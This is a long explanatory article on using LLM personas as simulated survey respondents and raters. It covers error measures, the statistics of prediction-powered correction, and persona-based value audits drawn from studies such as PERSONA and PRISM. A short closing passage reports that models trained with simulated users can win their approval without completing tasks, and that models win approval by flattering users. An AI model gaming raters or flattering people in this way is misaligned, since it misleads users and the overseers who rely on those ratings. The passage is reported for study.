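Same-answer rate = Σ p(k)², summed over all answers k.

Pew asked people how often they have trouble falling asleep, with five answers from "every day" to "never". Two people chosen at random would give the same answer about 27% of the time. Two AI twins would do so about 64% of the time, because 77% of the twins chose "some days".

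In the Korean study, the personas also answered three of the environmental questions in their original form, picking a first and a second choice from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

A simpler check is to count the answers that nobody chose. Pew Research Center found that 47% of questions in the simulated surveys had at least one such answer, while no question in the real surveys did. The unchosen answers were often strong opinions. For example, 11% of Americans think that abortion should be illegal in all cases, but no twin in the sample chose that answer, so a simulated consultation on abortion law would have missed this group.

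Other common measures, such as correlation, don't detect this problem. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, cites early work in which GPT-3's simulated respondents correlated with real ones at 0.90 to 0.94. But a correlation can stay high when every answer moves towards the middle of the scale. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models chose the ends of a scale 22 points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 points more often, and that comparisons based on correlation did not reveal this.

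Adding randomness to the model's answers doesn't help much. In the main Korean test, the model always gave its most probable answer. When Jang and colleagues instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, the average gap stayed at 31 points. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* also finds that noisier answers don't help, but that lasting differences in outlook between members of the same party do. Its tests covered only American political surveys.

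### How a perfect total can be wrong

An invented example shows why a team needs to run all of these checks. Suppose half of a population lives in cities and half in the country, and 70% of city residents and 30% of country residents favour the car ban.

| | City | Country | Total | Error in total | Error within groups | Direction | Same-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 30% | 50% | – | – | – | 58% |
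| Swapped groups | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0 | 40 | Wrong | 58% |
| Stereotyped groups | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 30 | Right | 100% |
| Identical groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 20 | Tie | 50% |

All three simulations have the correct total. If the government used the one with swapped groups to decide where to hold public meetings, it would hold them in the wrong places. The stereotyped version has no rural supporters, and the version with identical groups shows no conflict between city and country.

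Judging a simulation by whether it identifies the most popular answer is even riskier. Researchers at Prolific, an online survey platform, used several methods to simulate a politically representative sample of 996 Americans. Andrew Gordon, the first author of their preprint, wrote on LinkedIn that the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was "among the best at calling the plurality winner", according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

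### Stability across models and wordings

A simulation can also come close to the benchmark by luck. To see how much a result depends on the team's technical choices, the team can run the simulation twice, changing only the model or the wording of the prompt, and compare the shares s₁ and s₂:

Instability = (1/K) × Σ |s₁(k) − s₂(k)|, summed over all answers k.

In response to a Pew question about whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, 70% of Claude Opus 4.6's twins and 100% of GPT-5.1's said they were dissatisfied. Because the question has two possible answers, the instability is the difference between these shares, or 30 points.

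Pew Research Center gave both models the same 6,700 profiles and the January questionnaire. Their average errors were similar, at 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT, but the publics they simulated were very different.

| January 2026 | People | Opus twins | GPT twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Think most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
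| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Republicans who call China an enemy | 28% | 15% | 44% |

GPT tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle, so the midpoint bias in *Plausible but Not Valid* is not common to all models. This difference reversed the result for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. He was popular with 74% of real Republicans and 85% of their Opus twins, but 63% of the GPT twins had an unfavourable view of him. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, since both estimated that nearly every American was concerned about the price of petrol, when 68% were.

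The form of the question can matter even more than the model. When the Korean personas had to choose between two technologies for the state to promote, 12% preferred renewable energy to recycling. When they ranked their top two from the survey's original eight options, and the researchers scored the answers as the survey had done, the figure was 94%. The real figure was 51%. Across the seven questions that allowed this comparison, the average error was 29 points for the simple choice and 31 for the original format, so a team that looked only at the average would think the result was stable.

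Smaller changes also affect the results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that the order and labels of the options influence a model's answers, and Taday Morocho and colleagues cite research in which results changed when the provider updated the model. For this reason, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers have to establish accuracy for the particular model, version, prompt and use. A team should at least shuffle the options, rephrase the questions, try a second model, and ask the same personas again to see whether they repeat their answers.

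### Where simulations have done better

Pew, Prolific and Verasight all rely on human surveys, so they have an interest in concluding that people are irreplaceable. The Korean team, from two universities, reached similar results, which supports the three organisations' findings. Other findings are more favourable to simulated publics, though some come from tests of an easier task than reproducing a public's opinions.

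*Position* (2025), a paper in defence of simulated participants, cites a test by Hewitt and colleagues that covered 70 experiments on representative American samples. In these experiments, some people see a message or other treatment, others don't, and researchers measure the difference between the groups. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. A simulation can predict effects well and still be wrong about levels of support. If it overstates support for a policy by 15 points in both groups, the error disappears when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. This makes simulation more promising for choosing between two versions of a leaflet than for finding out how many people agree with it.

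Luttmer, an economist at Dartmouth College, reports that in experiments on which of two or more life stories people prefer, a model's choice predicts a person's choice better than another person's does. That is useful for estimating typical preferences, but a simulation in which every persona gives the same answer could do this too. If people split 70 to 30, a model that always gives the majority answer matches a random person 70% of the time, while another random person does so only 58% of the time.

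The comparison of European simulators described earlier suggests that large errors are not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5's error on new questions was 3.3 points, far smaller than any average error in the Pew or Korean results, although the tasks and measures differ.

### Better models and richer profiles

Defenders of simulated publics can reply that the gap will close as models improve and profiles become more detailed. Both models that Pew Research Center tested already have successors, and Pew accepts that newer models could reduce the error.

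So far, newer models have not been consistently more accurate. In the Korean test, GPT-6-sol was off by 31 points and the much older GPT-4.1-mini by 30. On five questions from American surveys, with American personas, their errors were 33 and 28 points. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins also hardly improved with a newer model. This may be because developers train models to give good answers, which are often not typical ones. On factual questions, a more knowledgeable model has to suppress more knowledge to play someone who doesn't know the answer.

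The evidence for richer profiles is stronger when the details come from real people. Park and colleagues got more accurate twins from interviews than from demographic data, whereas the invented life stories in the Korean study made no difference. But Pew's twins had 71 real opinions each and were still off by 12 points on average. In the Prolific study, giving the model each person's interview transcript halved the loss of variation between respondents, but the simulated answers were still less accurate than the model's direct estimate of the overall distribution, made without any information about the participants. Simulations based on demographic profiles had roughly three times the error of that estimate.

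Richer profiles also reduce the savings that make simulation attractive, because somebody has to interview the people first. The profiles go out of date too. The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, after Pew had collected its profiles. In the next survey, 93% of Republican twins approved of the American strikes, compared with 67% of real Republicans. A team can add recent news to the prompt, but the model still has to predict how people reacted to it.

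Asking the model differently may help more than either remedy. When the Prolific researchers had each persona give a probability for every answer instead of choosing one, the error fell by 35 to 48%. Pew Research Center had each twin choose a single answer, but acknowledges that asking a model directly for the overall percentages is generally more accurate. It kept the twins because they show for which groups and questions the simulation is inaccurate. A simulation can therefore achieve a smaller error than Pew's 12 points, at least for national totals. But no method in the Prolific study was as accurate as a second sample of real people, and reweighting the answers did not remove the remaining error.

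The reply may be right for some questions and groups, but a team can't assume that it is right for its own. A simulation of the car ban needs a benchmark on transport policy that includes enough rural drivers to check their answers separately. Before seeing the results, the team should decide how much error it can accept. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* sorts outcomes into trusting the simulation, correcting it with human data, and abandoning it. If the simulation overstates rural support by a similar amount on every benchmark question, a statistical correction may be enough. If its errors change direction from one question to the next, the team has little basis for correcting the answer to a question it hasn't put to real people.

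## Correcting a simulated public with a human sample

A team can measure a simulation's error on a new question by asking the same question of a small sample of real people and of simulated versions of those people. The team then corrects the result from a much larger simulated sample by the difference between the real and simulated answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and showed that it works with any machine-learning system, however unreliable. Survey statisticians already knew the formula for averages as the difference estimator. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed using the method with language models, with human subjects as the gold standard.

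The usual alternative to correction is to check a simulation on some questions and then trust it on similar ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that such checks can't rule out systematic error, even if the model is usually right. They cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. When the researchers used these labels in a regression in place of human ones, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

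### How the correction works

In this invented example, a government asks 400 randomly chosen adults whether they support the car ban. It builds a digital twin of each person from their age, sex, region and income, and asks the twins the same question. It then builds 10,000 more simulated respondents from census records in the same way. Support is 48% among the 400 people, 60% among their twins and 62% among the 10,000. Since the twins overstate support by 12 points, the corrected estimate is 62 − 12, or 50%.

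In general, if Y is a person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and f is a simulated answer, then

Estimate = (1/N) Σ f(j) + (1/n) Σ [Y(i) − f(i)].

The first sum covers the N = 10,000 simulated respondents, and the second covers the n = 400 people and their twins. If both groups represent the same population, their simulated answers have the same expected average. These averages cancel, leaving the true average of the human answers. The corrected estimate is therefore unbiased, even if the model overstates support by 30 points.

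The same calculation can be written as 48 + (62 − 60), which shows what the simulation contributes. The twins of the 400 were 2 points less favourable than the 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many people of the kinds who oppose the ban, so the correction raises the human result by 2 points.

### When the correction adds noise

An unbiased estimate can still be far off by chance. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the square root of the estimate's variance. For the corrected estimate,

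Variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

The first term is tiny when N is 10,000. The second depends on how much the twins' errors vary from person to person, and so on the correlation ρ between people's answers and their twins' answers:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρ × sd(Y) × sd(f),

where sd is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A positive correlation means that the twins of supporters say yes more often than the twins of opponents do. If ρ is 0.2, the variance of the errors is 0.250 + 0.240 − 0.098, or 0.392, while the variance of the human answers is only 0.250. The errors among the 400 pairs alone give a standard error of 3.1 points, and chance variation among the 10,000 raises it to 3.2. Without any simulation, the standard error of the 400 human answers is 2.5 points.

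The corrected estimate is then only as precise as an ordinary survey of about 249 people, so the government would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the 10,000 simulated answers. In this example, the full correction improves precision only if the correlation is above about 0.5.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the simulation a weight λ. The estimate becomes

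48 + λ × (62 − 60).

A weight of 1 gives the full correction and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = ρ × [sd(Y) / sd(f)] / (1 + n/N).

At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is about 0.2 and the estimate is 48.4%. At a correlation of 0.7, the best weight is about 0.69 and the estimate is 49.4%. In practice the team has to estimate the weight from its data, but the resulting estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the human sample alone.

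The gain is easiest to understand as an effective sample size, the number of people an ordinary survey would need for the same precision. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the largest possible reduction in variance as ρ²/(1 + n/N), so

Effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)].

| Correlation | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight | Effective sample size, 10,000 simulated | Effective sample size, unlimited simulated |
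|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 points | 2.4 points | 416 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 2.2 points | 527 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points | 756 | 784 |

At a correlation of 0.2, 10,000 simulated answers are worth 16 extra people, and adding more simulated answers would never raise that to 17. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a guide to free software for analysing such experiments, puts the cost of a typical survey response at several dollars. At that price, interviewing 16 more people might be cheaper than running the simulation.

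### What the method assumes

The human and simulated samples must represent the same population, through either random sampling or weighting. Wei and Zhu (2026) warn in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that the simulated averages may not cancel out if the two sources cover different populations or measure people's attributes differently. For example, if the 400 were volunteers from a website and the 10,000 came from the census, the 2-point difference between their simulated answers might only reflect who visits the website.

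The team also has to simulate both groups in the same way. If it builds detailed twins of 400 people from two-hour interviews, it can't use those twins' errors to correct 10,000 personas built only from census attributes, because the two kinds of persona may make different errors. It would need interview transcripts for the 10,000 as well. A team with an existing panel of 1,052 interview-based twins, like the one Park and colleagues built, could put a new question to 400 of the real people and use the twins of the other 652. With so few extra twins, the 400 would be worth 410 people at a correlation of 0.2 and 574 at 0.7.

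The model must also make its predictions without using the 400 people's answers, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If the team trains the model on those answers, or picks the prompt that fits them best, the twins' errors will look smaller than they are. A team that needs the same answers for training can use the method from Zrnic and Candès's *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which divides the people into groups and predicts each group's answers with a model trained only on the other groups' answers.

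### How well twins track individuals

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations close to the bottom of the range in the table. The researchers used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, and invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their digital twins was 0.197. It was 0.145 for personas with only demographic attributes, so several hundred extra answers per person added little. The best of the models and settings tested reached 0.232. At that correlation, the 400 people in the car-ban example would be worth about 422. Correlations were lower for political outcomes.

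Park and colleagues report a much higher correlation for their interview-based twins, but they calculated it differently. They compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions, while Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared answers across many people. A twin can do well on the first measure just by agreeing with statements that nearly everyone accepts and disagreeing with those that nearly everyone rejects. Only the second measure shows whether the twins' answers distinguish supporters of a policy from opponents, which the correction depends on.

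High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high correlation either. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic attributes might both answer 3, while more detailed twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the detailed twins put the two people in the right order. A correction can remove the detailed twins' shared one-point error and still use the difference between their answers.

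Without a correction, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average is therefore roughly as accurate as asking ten people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses a similar number as a general measure of a simulation's quality. This number is also called an effective sample size, but it measures how many people a simulation can stand in for by itself, not how much it adds to a human sample.

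Wang and colleagues used the original Twin-2K-500 data to compare people and twins in 12 behavioural experiments, each with two conditions. They measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within each condition, so that reproducing the difference between conditions would not raise it. The median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the effect was fairly close for the two groups, at 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about which people would answer differently from the rest of their group. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found a similar contrast in a Dutch survey panel. Personas built from people's earlier answers improved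 the match with the overall distribution of answers but were still limited in predicting individuals' answers.

A team that wants to interview fewer people can work out the correlation it needs. If it planned to interview N₀ people and interviews only n, the simulation can make up for the missing interviews only if

ρ² > 1 − n/N₀.

Replacing a tenth of the interviews therefore requires a correlation above 0.32, and replacing half requires one above 0.71. None of the 12 experiments reached 0.32.

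### Gains in national surveys

Wei and Zhu applied the method to 37 opinion-related outcomes from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health outcomes from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey, both from the United States. Their large sample was more than three million records from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They could give the predictors only attributes that appeared in both the American Community Survey and the survey that supplied the outcome, such as age, education, occupation and income.

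The best language-model predictions increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.8% for the opinion survey and 2.6% for the health survey. The opinion survey had 3,544 respondents, so this was like adding about 100. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys did better, with average gains of 7.5% and 12.2%. These models cost little to run and don't use personas, so a government that regularly asks the same question has little reason to use a simulated public for this purpose.

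The case for using a language model is stronger when a question is new and there are no answers to train on. In a test on how people rate their own health, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reached a correlation of 0.44, about as good as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers. At that correlation, the 400 people in the car-ban example would give an estimate about as precise as 493 people would without the simulation. But self-rated health was one of the most predictable outcomes in the study, and age, education and income only weakly predicted many social and political attitudes. Wei and Zhu suggest that more detailed records, including data on where people live, could increase the gains. For the car ban, records on car ownership and commuting would probably be the most useful, if the team could get them for both samples.

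### Small samples of Brazilian voters

An earlier experiment, with models that are long out of date, found a much larger gain from a much smaller sample. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Visitors saw two policies at a time from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and chose the one they preferred. The data contained 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 policies.

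The researchers trained six language models on the choices and demographic details of half the participants, then had them predict the choices of the other half. Meta's Llama 2 was the most accurate, with 76.7% of choices right, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo with 70.4%. Guessing would get half right. The researchers also compared the models with a rule that assumes left-wing participants always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also got between 65% and 77% of choices right when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. All six were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education.

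To test whether predictions could improve a random sample, the researchers calculated how often participants chose each policy when it appeared in a pair. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in these rates among all 267. The researchers then trained a model on the sample, and adding its predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised the figure to about 75%. When the random sample was 25% of participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

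This pattern makes sense because 13 people make only about 430 choices. Each policy appears in about 13 of those choices, so chance has a large effect on its win rate, and even a biased prediction can help. But Gudiño and colleagues added the predictions to the real choices without subtracting a measured error, so their method lacks the protection against bias that prediction-powered inference offers. In a larger sample, where chance matters less, the model's bias could outweigh the gain. They were also estimating the preferences of the 267 volunteers, not those of the Brazilian electorate.

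### What a correction cannot supply

If the 400 people in the car-ban example include no foreign residents, the 12-point correction does not measure the simulation's error for foreign residents. Even in a random sample of 400, a group that makes up 4% of the population would have only about 16 members, and the standard error of their average answer would be around 12 points. If simulated and human answers had a correlation of 0.2, adding the simulation would improve the precision of that average less than surveying one more member of the group.

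The team also cannot apply the national correction to every group. In April 2026, Pew's twins overstated President Trump's approval by 12 points overall, and subtracting 12 points from the 8% approval among Democratic twins would give −4%. Each group needs its own correction, based on enough of its own members. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* finds no universal minimum amount of human data, because the amount needed depends on factors including the group, the response rate and how much the answers vary.

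Correction also weakens the argument that a simulated public can include people who never answer surveys. Wei and Zhu note that the method does not by itself remove the bias caused when some people decline to take part. If opponents of the ban are less likely to respond than supporters with the same attributes, the corrected estimate will still overstate support. The team can simulate the people who declined, but it has no answers from them to check the simulation against.

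The method produces a number, so it cannot supply an argument that nobody has raised. The pensioner whose village has a broken charging point affects the estimate only if she is among the 400, and then only through her yes or no. The government could also ask those 400 people for their reasons, but it would learn them from the interviews rather than from the correction. The 10,000 simulated answers do not give anyone else a say in the decision. Whether an accurate estimate of public opinion gives a government authority to act on it is a separate question.

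## Scoring a model's values with simulated raters

Like a government with a new policy, a company training a chatbot has too few human opinions, but the company needs them on thousands of answers. If a user asks whether the state should ban new petrol cars, the chatbot might begin with the climate or with the cost to poorer drivers, and it might take a side. Rural drivers and city residents may well disagree about which answer is acceptable. An audit of the model's values estimates how many members of each group would approve of what it writes.

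To run such an audit with a simulated public, a team collects prompts on which people's values differ and has the model answer them. It then shows the answers to personas, each of which rates an answer or chooses between two. The approval of a group g is

Approval(g) = favourable ratings from personas in g / all ratings from personas in g.

The team compares these percentages across groups. If 85% of urban personas but only 40% of rural personas approve, the model seems to serve the urban group much better.

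The team can also train the model on the ratings. It usually turns them into preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the rater prefers. Training then makes the model more likely to write the preferred kind of answer, so errors in the ratings affect the model's behavior as well as any report of the results.

### Prompts from real people

PRISM, a dataset of 2023 conversations between people and chatbots, is a common source of prompts. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM-X* that PRISM's 1,500 participants, in 75 countries, first wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They then talked to chatbots about anything they liked, their values, or something controversial where they lived. They rated up to four models' replies to each opening prompt on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations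 and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants were disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking.

A developer with a new model can reuse PRISM's prompts but not its ratings, because nobody in PRISM saw the new model's answers. The prompts are still valuable, because an audit in which personas choose the subjects would miss some of the questions that divide people most. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play PRISM participants and start conversations, it tended towards general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to Britain.

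### PERSONA step by step

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) replaced PRISM's raters with personas so that anyone could test a new model on the same simulated public. The models it used are long out of date, but later researchers adopted the method.

The researchers built the personas from American Community Survey microdata. GPT-4 discarded about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. The researchers then added personality scores drawn from published statistics, and values and quirks from a list they had compiled. GPT-4 wrote the remaining details, such as lifestyle. Invented details of this sort moved simulated votes to the left in Li and colleagues' experiments. The final set had 1,586 personas.

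The researchers kept 3,868 of PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts. They dropped prompts that were very short or had no question mark, and those that GPT-4 classified as uncontroversial. They then paired prompts and personas at random. Random pairing prevents a model from learning to guess someone's opinions from the subject alone, which it could do in PRISM because people chose their own subjects. It also means a persona may have to judge an answer to a question such a person would never ask.

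For each pairing, GPT-4 first wrote a default answer without seeing the persona. It then received the persona and rewrote the answer to reflect that persona's values. The dataset labels the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. It has 200 of these preference pairs for each of the 1,586 personas, or 317,200 in total, half for training and half for testing.

The label assumes that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. To check this, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the two answers, and it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had written both answers itself, one of them with instructions to please this persona. The result shows that GPT-4 can tell which answer it adapted to a profile, and the figure would be just as high if the adaptation relied on a caricature of such a person.

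Kirk and colleagues tested a similar assumption on real people and got a very different result. They invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 of them compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model from Meta, and another was a Llama model given a description of the participant, either basic demographics or a fuller profile written by GPT-4o. After the first reply, participants chose the ordinary model in 22.0% of trials and the one given their description in only 17.7%. This isn't a direct test of PERSONA, since small Llama models wrote these answers from scratch, and much of their disadvantage came from shorter replies. Still, a developer can't assume that people will prefer an answer adapted to their profile.

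The other two chatbots in the experiment were trained on real PRISM ratings, and participants liked both better. They chose the one trained on everybody's ratings in 28.5% of trials, and the one that also learned from each participant's own ratings in 31.8%.

### What agreement with human role-players shows

Castricato and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people. They recruited 80 participants online and gave each of them one of 20 personas to imitate, so that four people played each persona. Everyone answered ten questions by choosing the answer their persona would prefer. The researchers then compared the majority choice with the model's choice, using Cohen's kappa:

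κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The adjustment for chance matters here because two raters who each pick the rewritten answer 96% of the time, regardless of its content, will agree on 92% of pairs but have a kappa of 0. If both raters instead pick each answer half the time, agreement on 85% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.7.

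GPT-4's kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. The figure is imprecise for a single persona, since one changed answer out of ten moves kappa by 0.2 when the choices are evenly split. The paper is also inconsistent about whether GPT-4 or two other models agreed best with people.

A high kappa shows that GPT-4 and a person who reads the same profile draw similar conclusions from it, so the model can follow the instruction to play a role. It doesn't measure what real members of the group prefer, because the 80 participants were imitating the personas and did not have to resemble them. If GPT-4 and a young participant from a city both read the profile of a rural pensioner and assume that she opposes the car ban, they will agree even if most rural pensioners support the ban.

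*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) still uses this kind of check. AI judges compared models from the standpoint of a beginner or an advanced programmer, and six graduate students then checked the judgements by making the same comparisons in the same roles. Asking actual beginners could also have revealed stereotypes that the students and the AI judges share.

### Later preference datasets

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) applies PERSONA's role-play procedure to the profiles of all 1,500 PRISM participants. GPT-4o simulated about 110,000 preferences, and the researchers used some to train their model and the rest to test it. Because these preferences are GPT-4o's guesses about real people, a good test result shows that the method can learn how GPT-4o portrays people. *Drift* (2025) adds that a PRISM participant's self-description may not match how she rated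 answers.

Other projects draw their personas from different sources. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) simulates the daily routines of 1,000 personas from NVIDIA's American collection to train an assistant that offers help without being asked. *PLURAL* (2026) builds preference data from the answers of real survey respondents. It also tests the same method on about 1,300 invented personas connected with India, and trains one model on 5,000 examples from each source. The invented personas improved the model, but the paper concludes that data based on survey answers are more effective.

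### Persona raters against real raters

PERSONA had no ratings from the groups it simulated. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who judged how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They had 23 openly available models rate the same texts, first without a persona and then with one, such as a woman or a Black man. They measured how closely the spread of a model's ratings matched the real group's, using the same kind of 0-to-1 similarity score as Santurkar and colleagues.

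Without a persona, the models generally matched white raters better than Black or Asian ones, and people with a college degree better than people with less education. Personas are supposed to correct this imbalance, and in base models, which have only learned to predict text, they did bring the ratings closer to every group. In models further trained as assistants, personas improved the match for white people and men but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The losses were largest for offensiveness, which is probably the closest of the three tasks to a values audit. They were 0.074 for Black raters and 0.035 for Asian raters and for women.

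The reason becomes clearer when we compare how much a group's actual ratings differ from the average rater's with how much its persona changes an assistant model's ratings. All ratings range from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference from average | Change caused by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
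| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Real women rated the texts about as offensive as everyone else did, but models playing women rated them as more offensive. The Black persona exaggerated a real difference, and the Asian persona moved politeness ratings in the wrong direction. Larger models did not respond to personas more accurately than smaller ones. Occhipinti and colleagues tested only English texts and models of up to 70 billion parameters. The largest commercial models might do better, though the results give no particular reason to expect it.

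A persona can also consist of a person's own earlier judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,200 choices by 32 trained raters, who compared two chatbot answers and could remain neutral. With no information about the rater, the models correctly predicted 45% of choices about harmlessness and 50% of choices about helpfulness, compared with 33% for guessing. With examples of the rater's own choices, the averages across all settings rose to 48% and 51%. The paper's recommended method, which gives the model eight examples with the rater's spoken explanation of each, reached 58% and 56%.

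The examples helped least when a rater disagreed with the majority. On those items, about a fifth of the total, the average simulation was right about 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. Raters who often disagreed with the others were also harder to simulate overall.

A simulation that predicts individuals poorly may still rank models well. In the experiment with returning PRISM participants, GPT-4o also played each person and ranked the four chatbots after reading that person's conversations. It identified the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The favourites implied by participants' own numerical ratings matched their explicit rankings 69% of the time. Yet the chatbots' overall popularity among simulated raters correlated with their real popularity at 0.99. The simulation swapped the top two chatbots, which were close in real popularity,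 but it separated the popular chatbots from the unpopular ones. This favourable result comes from GPT-4o judging Llama models, not its own writing.

The order of the answers also affected the simulated raters far more than it affected people. When GPT-4o held the conversations as well as judging them, it chose the chatbot listed first in its prompt as the best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%. For people, the figures were 24% and 29%. Because the researchers had shuffled the order, no chatbot gained from this overall. In an audit with a fixed order, this bias could easily decide the result.

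### How circularity inflates a score

Another problem with using simulated raters to test a language model is that a language model also plays the raters. It may approve of an answer for the same reasons that led the tested model to write it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, calls it "somewhat circular" to check simulated preferences against datasets that were themselves modelled.

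Suppose that a chatbot's answer recommends the car ban and that 40% of rural drivers really approve of this answer. Without a persona, the model that plays the raters approves of it 90% of the time. As a simplification, treat the simulated rating as a weighted average of the two, where w is the weight on the model's own view:

Simulated approval = w × model's own approval + (1 − w) × real approval.

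If w is 0.6, the audit reports 70% support (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40) among rural drivers for an answer that most of them reject.

The error is w × (model's own approval − real approval), or 30 points. Suppose that 85% of city residents approve of the same answer. Their simulated approval is 88%, only 3 points too high. The audit is therefore least accurate about the people who disagree most with the model, although finding them is a main reason for running it. It also understates the difference between the groups, showing 18 points instead of 45. A developer who had promised to investigate any difference above 20 points would therefore not investigate this one.

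Real personas don't always fit this formula. They can overshoot, as the Black persona did for offensiveness, or move ratings away from the group's. But a large w is a realistic concern. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), which covers ratings of search results, reports that most models' ratings with a persona stayed close to their ratings without one, and that adding a persona did not consistently bring them closer to human judgements. Simulated raters may also be generally too generous. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators, all using AI agents to complete tasks, and finds that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback.

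### Training on circular ratings

Circularity is more harmful if the developer trains on the ratings. The next table compares keeping the original answer about the car ban with training the model towards each of three alternatives. The figures are invented, and w is still 0.6.

| Answer | Model's own approval | Real rural approval | Simulated rural approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 40% | 70% |
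| More polished | 100% | 40% | 76% |
| More one-sided | 100% | 30% | 72% |
| More about rural costs | 65% | 60% | 63% |

Training favours the polished answer, which scores 6 points higher than the original while real approval stays at 40%. The one-sided answer also scores higher than the original, although it has a quarter fewer real supporters. The answer that rural drivers like best gets the lowest score, so training moves the model away from it. With this weight, each point of approval that the model adds from its own view can offset a loss of up to 1.5 points among real people.

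*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the same risk in training with simulated users, who tend to go along with a model's mistakes. A model in training can exploit this to gain their approval without completing its task. How often this harms real users is much less clear. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) presents itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's work with people.

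Human ratings also have problems. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, models trained on PRISM ratings wrote longer answers, flattered users more and behaved more like a friend, and people rewarded all three. The simulated raters rewarded length and flattery about as strongly as people did, so switching between human and simulated raters would not expose a model that wins approval by flattering.

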